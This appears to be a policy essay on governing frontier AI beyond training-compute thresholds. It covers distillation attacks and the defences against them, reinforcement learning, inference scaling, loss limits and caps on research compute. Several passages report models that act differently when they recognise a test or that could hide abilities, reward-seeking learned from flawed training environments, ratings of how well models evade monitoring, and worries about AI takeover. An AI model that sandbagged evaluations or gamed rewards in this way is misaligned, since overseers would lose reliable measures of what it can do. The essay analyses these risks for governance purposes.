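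Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude come to only 1.5 billion tokens, so Claude was probably not the main source of DeepSeek's progress, unless the company had other accounts that Anthropic missed.

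Providers can't see all distillation. Resellers can mix a distiller's requests with those of ordinary customers. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct extraction, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. If the teacher is an open-weight model running on the developer's own chips, nobody else sees the traffic.

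### Measures against unauthorised copying

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic stopped newer accounts from editing a conversation's history to get at hidden reasoning, and added classifiers that block attempts to extract it. It says the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

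Whether that is enough depends on where the true figure falls in the range. A 90% cut to a collection of 100 billion tokens leaves 10 billion, which is more than DeepSeek needed for its Qwen student models, while a 99% cut leaves 1 billion. Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it detects.

In November, OpenAI published internal test results in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. O’Shei, a software blogger, objects that customers also need to read a model's reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. Protection against copying therefore makes AI agents harder for users to supervise.

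The defences also reduce revenue, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing requests that would have amounted to trillions of tokens. A company with weaker defences could take that business, which is why Anthropic wants the whole industry to act.

The US government has mostly relied on warnings so far. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026, and the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

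By mid-October the US government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Members of both parties then proposed a bill to have the federal government write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

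The companies' defences may already be having an effect. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A single unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the meantime, Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

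## Reinforcement learning and inference-time computation

Distillation stops helping once nobody is training a stronger teacher. Two other methods can improve a model without a teacher or a larger pretraining run. Reinforcement learning trains the model further on its own attempts at tasks, rewarding the successful ones. Inference-time compute leaves the parameters unchanged and lets the finished model do more computation on each question. A rule that covers only pretraining would miss reinforcement learning, and none of the four laws with compute thresholds counts inference-time compute.

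### Learning from successful attempts

Reinforcement learning works best on problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. With 1 point for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the computer adjusts the parameters to increase

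Σ (reward − average reward) × ln p(attempt)

where p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to that whole attempt. Correct attempts have a weight of 0.75 and become more likely, while wrong ones have a weight of −0.25 and become less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve only some of the time. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for this, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

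The method uses a lot of compute for what it teaches. Writing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and attempts of 20,000 tokens, one round on one problem costs

16 × 20,000 × 8 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP

and yields 16 verdicts of right or wrong. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would take three quarters of the compute and correct the model at every token. But ordinary text rarely shows how to notice a mistake and try another approach, which a model can learn from its own attempts.

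### Higher scores at the same loss

If this training adds capability that pretraining loss doesn't capture, models with the same loss should differ in what they can do. Figures that Kaplan published with Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026 show such differences clearly. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
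|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have nearly equal loss, but the last scores more than ten points above the first. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's figures fit what outsiders knew about its models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that later training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. GPT-4.5 had about ten times more pretraining than its predecessors, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, while o3, which used GPT-4o as its base, scored 22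 points above it.

The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable. The companies measured loss on different data, so 0.279 can't be read as a better result than 0.904. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Comparisons within one company are safer, but they still don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, but o3 also reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4o doesn't, so the 22-point gain includes the benefit of that extra computation.

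Loss and capability have also diverged in the other direction. OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply since early 2026 without an equal speed-up in its capability scores, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A regulator therefore can't convert one measure into the other at a fixed rate.

Reinforcement learning may also explain some of the recent acceleration in AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar, roughly twofold speed-up in late 2025. The blogger suggests that theirs came later because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement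 learning later.

METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research. If hardware stalls, that help might make up for missing chips, whereas reinforcement learning, which is nostalgebraist's explanation, uses more of them. The timing fits nostalgebraist's account but doesn't rule out METR's, since coding agents were also improving quickly in late 2025.

### How large reinforcement learning runs have become

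Some developers now use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly used similar amounts for each, and puts its reinforcement learning at about 10^26 FLOP (*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025). Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

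The state laws cover such runs. They count compute used for reinforcement learning, and Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone would bring it to about the 10^26 threshold. In the EU, a company that trained someone else's open model further, using as much compute as the original training, would far exceed the one-third threshold and become the model's provider.

Models can stay below a compute threshold even when regulators count every stage of training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer would then be under the threshold because its methods were efficient, not because the law left out a stage of training.

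Developers can also scale up reinforcement learning only once without a large increase in total training compute. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by 50 raises the total by about half. Once it takes 50%, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the gains since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which developers can't repeat on a fixed stock of chips.

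It is less clear how soon the gains themselves run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and a run with a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%. The first tenfold increase over C_mid therefore adds 41 percentage points, and the second adds 8.

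Later studies couldn't confirm where the ceiling is. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve that levels off and a line that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute both fit the data well. The experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) didn't reach the ceiling, because running every model that far would have taken substantially more compute.

The largest developers train for much longer than these experiments did. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted its curves to the first 200 training steps and checked them up to step 350, while Microsoft AI (2026) reports runs of thousands of steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Ord says Grok 4's performance doesn't seem to have improved much given the large amount of compute used, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. A developer might get better results from the same compute by training on better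 problems.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way for a trained model to use extra computation is to write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Each new token depends on those already written, so the model can store intermediate results, check them and try another approach when one fails. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to make better use of the extra length.

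The model can also make many separate attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one right answer, and fifty give 92%. But the user still needs a way to recognise the right answer. If the task is to make code pass a test, a program can check each attempt. Without a check, the user can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

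Teams of agents combine the two methods. One copy of the model splits up a job, other copies work on the parts, and the first puts the results together. This saves time when the parts are independent, but otherwise the copies use much of their computation sharing information with one another.

These methods can substitute for training. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, cites work in which smaller models that used their inference compute well beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks. It also stresses that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

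### What a long query costs

The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run.

| Job | Tokens | FLOP | Jobs that would equal the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 8 × 10^14 | 45 billion |
| Long task by one agent | 50 million | 4 × 10^19 | 900,000 |
| Very long software project | 1 billion | 8 × 10^20 | 45,000 |
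| 10,000 agents on long tasks | 500 billion | 4 × 10^23 | 90 |

The figures of 50 million and 1 billion tokens come from real tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has given agents 50 million tokens for one hacking task, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model that used up to 1 billion to rebuild existing software from scratch. The FLOP figures are probably somewhat high, because token counts in such tests include text that the agent rereads at each step, and a computer can store much of that work instead of repeating it.

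A long task uses 50,000 times as much compute as a short answer but only about a millionth as much as the training run. Eight H100s in one server could hold this model at 8-bit precision and do the arithmetic for the long task in about three and a half hours at 40% utilisation. One agent working alone would take longer, because it writes one token at a time and can't keep the chips busy. The team of 10,000 agents would need about 1,000 H100s for twelve days.

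### How performance grows with inference

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They gave the models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, one to three orders of magnitude more than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one of the two versions of the test they learned whether each answer was right. The study also used AISI's existing data on two hacking tests, which covered ten models in total.

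Scores on research mathematics, difficult academic questions and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual token budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Splitting the tokens among separate attempts worked best on questions the model could answer without tools, and worst on tasks where it had to build on its earlier work. The mathematics result is based on only twelve problems.

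In hacking, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that leading models could do 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. Twenty times as many tokens therefore bought tasks seven times as long:

ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

If task length grows as the 0.65th power of tokens, doubling task length takes about three times as many tokens. AISI had found that task length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, with the budget held at 2.5 million tokens. The sevenfold gain in task length therefore equals about 13 months of progress at that rate, and a user can get it without waiting for a new model.

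In these hacking tests, the agent could see when it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. AISI thinks extra compute may help less where feedback is missing, late or noisy. Making a biological weapon involves slow and uncertain laboratory work, so long reasoning may increase the risk from biological weapons less than the risk from hacking.

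Returns also diminish as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using chess-style Elo ratings to compare each system with itself at different budgets. Taking the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, the odds are ten to one that it produces the best attempt, and a 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one. Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain length, continuing one session gained less than starting separate ones.

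Using more tokens also doesn't always fix a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to improve other models. On a set of easy arithmetic problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used the extra compute to refine their first strategy when they needed a different one.

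### Ord's argument about governance

Ord set out what this means for regulators in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which he revised that October. In his main scenario, pretraining stays at about the level of GPT-5, or advances slowly, while new capabilities come from using more compute each time somebody runs a model.

Training-compute thresholds would then become a poorer guide to capability. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference could perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. Most of that range is above the state thresholds, but the model's training compute, as legally defined, would still be 10^25 FLOP.

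Some of the other effects would help governments. If the best performance takes 100 times as much inference, a developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The first systems to match people at a job might then cost more than the people, which would give officials and safety researchers time to study the systems before they spread. Stolen or openly published weights would also be worth less to anyone who wanted to use them widely, because the user would still have to pay for the inference. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon. That person could afford heavy inference, which would make more models good enough for the purpose.

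He is less sure about inference that developers run internally. A company could let a model reason for a long time, train it to give the same answers more quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model. This might speed up progress and leave governments knowing less about the best systems. Anthropic already has an unreleased model that scores 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Existing rules would count only part of the compute used for this kind of training, as with distillation.

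Pretraining hasn't followed Ord's main scenario. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, but by November 2026 it had fallen to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model. Pretraining has therefore improved while reasoning has grown longer. Ord's point about thresholds still holds, since most of Anthropic's recent models also took less than 10^26 FLOP, but the drop in the number of copies is less certain.

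Later work on governance mostly accepts that thresholds are not enough on their own. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that they still work as a first filter but can't be a complete system of regulation. The paper sorts controls on inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready the technology for each is. It criticizes engineers for designing these controls without considering how a law would use them, and policy writers for not considering whether the duties they propose could be enforced.

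Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't work well. A harmless chatbot running on the 400-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 FLOP after 125 billion short answers, while a single dangerous task of 50 million tokens would add almost nothing.

### How much inference a stall would leave

A hardware stall would directly limit heavy inference. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could provide enough compute for the example model to complete one 50-million-token task every second, or 86,400 a day. The same chips could instead generate 50,000 short answers a second, so running a 50-million-token task for every user would mean serving far fewer people.

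If the number of tasks stayed the same and chip capacity kept growing at the current 2.5× a year, users could get 20 times as much computation per task after 3.3 years. In a chip stall, with spending still rising 1.7× a year, this would take 5.6 years. If algorithms also cut running costs threefold each year, the times would fall to 1.5 and 1.8 years, respectively. In a complete freeze, the only gain would come from algorithms, and reinforcement learning would compete with experiments for the same chips.

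Barnett therefore suggests that if dangerous inference needs a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. This is plausible for AI systems doing large-scale research, because even the team of 10,000 agents would need more chips than the roughly 750 H100s that trigger the US licensing rule for remote access. But monitoring large clusters wouldn't catch the single server that could carry out one long hacking task. Barnett's plan allows people to keep running existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. If one were, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

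Inference is also easier than training to spread across many sites. Chips in a pretraining run have to exchange data constantly, so developers keep them close together, but different users' questions can be processed separately. Ord therefore expects less need for huge single data centres. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because separate sites can generate attempts at tasks and send them to a central cluster, which updates the model.

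Governments can still estimate how much inference a country or company could run by counting its chips, but a chip count doesn't show what a particular server is being used for. A company that hosts a model can at least see the requests. If someone downloads a model and misuses it, they may be the only person who sees the requests.

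## What regulators could watch instead of training runs

A model can now become more capable through better algorithms, distillation or longer reasoning, with little change in the FLOP counted toward compute thresholds. Regulators could watch several other things, so the argument's fourth premise, that they have no alternative, is wrong. If hardware stalled, a useful alternative would have to detect improvements that a developer made with chips it already owned.

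Many of these ideas come from a debate about "pacing" AI. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop tools for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains that pacing means choosing how fast AI development goes, and complains that nobody knows what this would involve. Since then, researchers and two chief scientists have made more specific proposals.

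### Thresholds that fall over time

The smallest change would be to keep counting training compute but lower the threshold regularly. Developers would still estimate their compute, and cloud providers could still check the estimates.

To lower the threshold at the right rate, the regulator has to know a, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but estimates of it vary widely. If California assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true gain was sixfold, its threshold would be eight times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would make it eight times too low.

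Even a correct rate soon brings in small developers. Here is what happens to a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls sixfold a year during a chip stall, with chips at 2025 prices:

| Years from start | Threshold | H100s for a 100-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $76 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 480 | $13 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 80 | $2.1 million |
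| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 | $350,000 |

By the third year the rule would apply to university groups and small start-ups, many of which could train models on their own machines, where no cloud provider could check the figures. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would spare these groups by covering only large developers, but it would also exempt developers who catch up later at low cost. Regulators could compromise by asking small developers only for a notice and a short set of safety tests. This is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted from thresholds, and it would work for a few years.

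### The size of the developer

A law could also apply to a company because of its size, regardless of how much compute its models use. The state laws partly do this, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Research spending would be a better measure than revenue, because a company can spend billions on research before it sells anything. Financial auditors already check this spending in company accounts.

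This kind of rule can cover the largest developers without measuring algorithmic progress. Anthropic would remain covered even if every Claude model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In a hardware stall, a company that moved money from chips to researchers' salaries would be covered too.

The weakness is again that companies following the leader could stay below the limit. Suppose the law applies above $500 million a year in research spending, and the first company to develop a dangerous capability spends $2 billion on it. If the cost of matching that capability fell threefold a year, a company below the limit could afford it after about 15 months. At the sixteenfold catch-up rate it would take six months, though salaries don't fall as quickly as compute requirements. A size rule therefore covers the companies most likely to reach a new capability first, and gives governments some warning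 before others follow. It works best alongside a compute threshold, so that meeting either one brings a developer under the law.

### Tested capability

Regulators could base developers' duties on what a model can do. The EU's law already allows for this, since a model qualifies for such duties if technical tests show high-impact capabilities. Developers, government bodies such as AISI or independent groups such as METR can run the tests. Because the tests are run on the finished model, it doesn't matter whether its abilities came from more chips, better algorithms or a teacher model.

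AISI's hacking tests showed that the amount of inference matters, so a law would have to set how much computation testers should allow. Someone could still use more later.

Good tests also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would take a little over 14 months to outgrow a set of tasks 16 times as long as they can manage today. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare, since testers pay skilled people to do them for comparison.

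A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test", and that regulators should govern through inquiry instead. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2, the strongest of four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, also showed the most awareness of being tested.

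Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government develop its own means of measuring capability, with a combined index that includes some private benchmarks. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training for the test, but a model could still hide an ability. Testing also has to wait until the developer has trained the model, a delay that is less of a problem for a reporting law than for a ban.

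### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss appeals to Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI partly because it is available earlier. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. He therefore wants companies to track progress in prediction. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone.

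Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls loss a natural metric for setting limits, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who hopes the field will agree on some.

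A loss limit would account for better pretraining algorithms on fixed hardware without anyone having to estimate a. If new methods halved the compute needed to reach a loss of 0.80, a limit set at that loss would apply at half the compute. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026. The limit would have applied in the same way whether the cause was more chips or better research.

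A common limit needs a common test, however. For now only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes. An auditor could keep a secret test text and calculate

loss per byte = −(Σ ln p(token)) / (number of bytes in the text)

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Dividing by bytes removes the advantage a company could get from splitting text differently. It wouldn't remove the advantage of having trained on similar text.

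Someone would also have to decide where to set the limits. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a reason to set the limits close together, so that developers stop and test often.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit.

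A model's loss doesn't reflect the capabilities it gains from reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's scale, a minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. So although a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, regulators couldn't assume that a model with a high loss is weak.

Loss is also easy to distort. A developer can change the way training ends, or what the model learns to predict, to make its measured loss worse without making the finished product worse. Customers never see the loss, so this does the company almost no harm. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan contrasts this with a capability index, which a company could lower only by selling a worse product or lying. The objection is less serious where outside evaluators can check the training records for suspicious changes.

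A limit on pretraining may lead companies to train smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a flaw in one training environment can teach a model to seek rewards in bad ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, and four models from one company are little evidence for a general rule.

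OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but replies that better pretraining also produces better monitoring models. That only partly answers the concern, because even an excellent monitor can't read reasoning that a model never wrote down, and would have to judge the model by its actions.

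A loss limit has another weakness that matters more in a hardware stall. Lorica reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Suppose a company waits at a limit for a year while its methods become 3.2 times as efficient, the rate estimated earlier for when training runs don't grow. When the limit moves, the company can use the whole gain at once, with the same chips. Until then, it can reach the existing limit with less than a third of the compute and use the rest for reinforcement learning.

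Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- overall capability after all training, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the model's ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how often people are still involved

He would combine these with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The company also says it delayed its next model's pretraining to improve security and alignment.

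These measures cover far more of what makes a model capable than loss does. But the capability index has the same weaknesses as any test, and someone would still have to decide what level on each measure should make a company stop.

### Accounting for research compute

A regulator could also limit the compute companies use for experiments, which algorithm research depends on. Training thresholds miss this compute because a company can run thousands of small experiments, each far below 10^25 FLOP. Enforcing a limit would require accounting for all the company's chips together.

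*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs these audited reports, even a limit that doesn't mention compute. Otherwise a company could obey the limit on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others.

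Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the accounts would work.

1. The company logs every job, with the chips and hours it used, who ran it, and for research jobs the code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to separate "capabilities" work from everything else.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
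4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with either. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting the figures first in the safety frameworks that California's law already requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements have legal consequences.

With these accounts in place, a company could shift compute away from capabilities work and prove it. Dean and Larsen give an invented example:

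| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen propose a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

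### What the cap would do in a hardware stall

Cutting capabilities work from 66% of compute to 15% would divide the compute it gets by 4.4. Greenblatt's formula gives compute a weight of 0.45, so research would slow by a factor of 4.4^0.45, or about 1.9. But the cap also covers the chips that run AI systems doing research. If AI systems did all the research, labor would shrink along with compute, and research would slow by the full factor of 4.4.

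The model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which leaves out labour, gives a similar range. Efficiency gains would at first fall from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.8-fold if research depended moderately on compute (λ = 0.5), and to 1.3-fold if it depended strongly (λ = 1).

Because the cap is a percentage, its effect fades as companies buy more chips. How quickly depends on hardware:

| Growth of the company's compute | Time until research compute is back at its old level |
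|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.3 years |
| 1.7× a year (chip stall, with industry spending still rising) | 2.8 years |
| None | Never |

A hardware stall would therefore make a cap on research compute more effective, contrary to the fourth premise. At today's rate of growth, the cap sets a company's research compute back about 16 months, close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year.

### Disputes over the research-compute cap

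The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. A better method for finding errors in a model may make it both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't use its remaining compute for safety research or for serving the public. They exclude some kinds of work but would rather count too much than too little.

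They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That is reasonable when estimating total computation, but it overlooks much algorithmic research. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of recent pretraining innovations with no more than eight H100s, which is less than 0.01% of the supply of a company with 100,000. The cap would slow the larger tests that show whether an idea works at scale, but researchers could still come up with ideas and try them on small models.

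The accounts could also be wrong. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, for example by using chips outside the accounts or mislabelling research. They think extra auditing could cut the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap might use 21% for research, which is 40% more than allowed. On Greenblatt's formula, that would make its research about 16% faster. An error of that size would weaken the cap but leave most of its effect.

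Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a way to avoid relying on the definition. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and could use the remaining 5% for anything. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so they would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities research there, where competitors could read it. But anything useful in the published work would also reach developers outside the scheme.

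Regulators could also restrict which AI systems may help with research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the TasteVal tests, leading models' efficiency in choosing experiments doubled about every three months, so a nine-month-old model would need about eight times as much compute to reach the same result. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would raise the compute needed by only about 11%. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to such delays or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect in the long run.

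Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. It is a useful precedent because it shows that a company can release such figures without exposing its methods. But the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic expects them to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

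A cap also does nothing about companies that haven't accepted it. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one side alone doesn't work. Lifland and colleagues reply that American restraint would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and fewer new methods to steal. The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American models, and sources disagree about that.

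### Restricting the research itself

The most direct way to stop algorithmic progress is to ban some of the research. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed this in 2025 as part of the international agreement Forethought discusses, which would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. A coalition led by the US and China would prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models on many small, scattered clusters would be banned because it makes verification harder.

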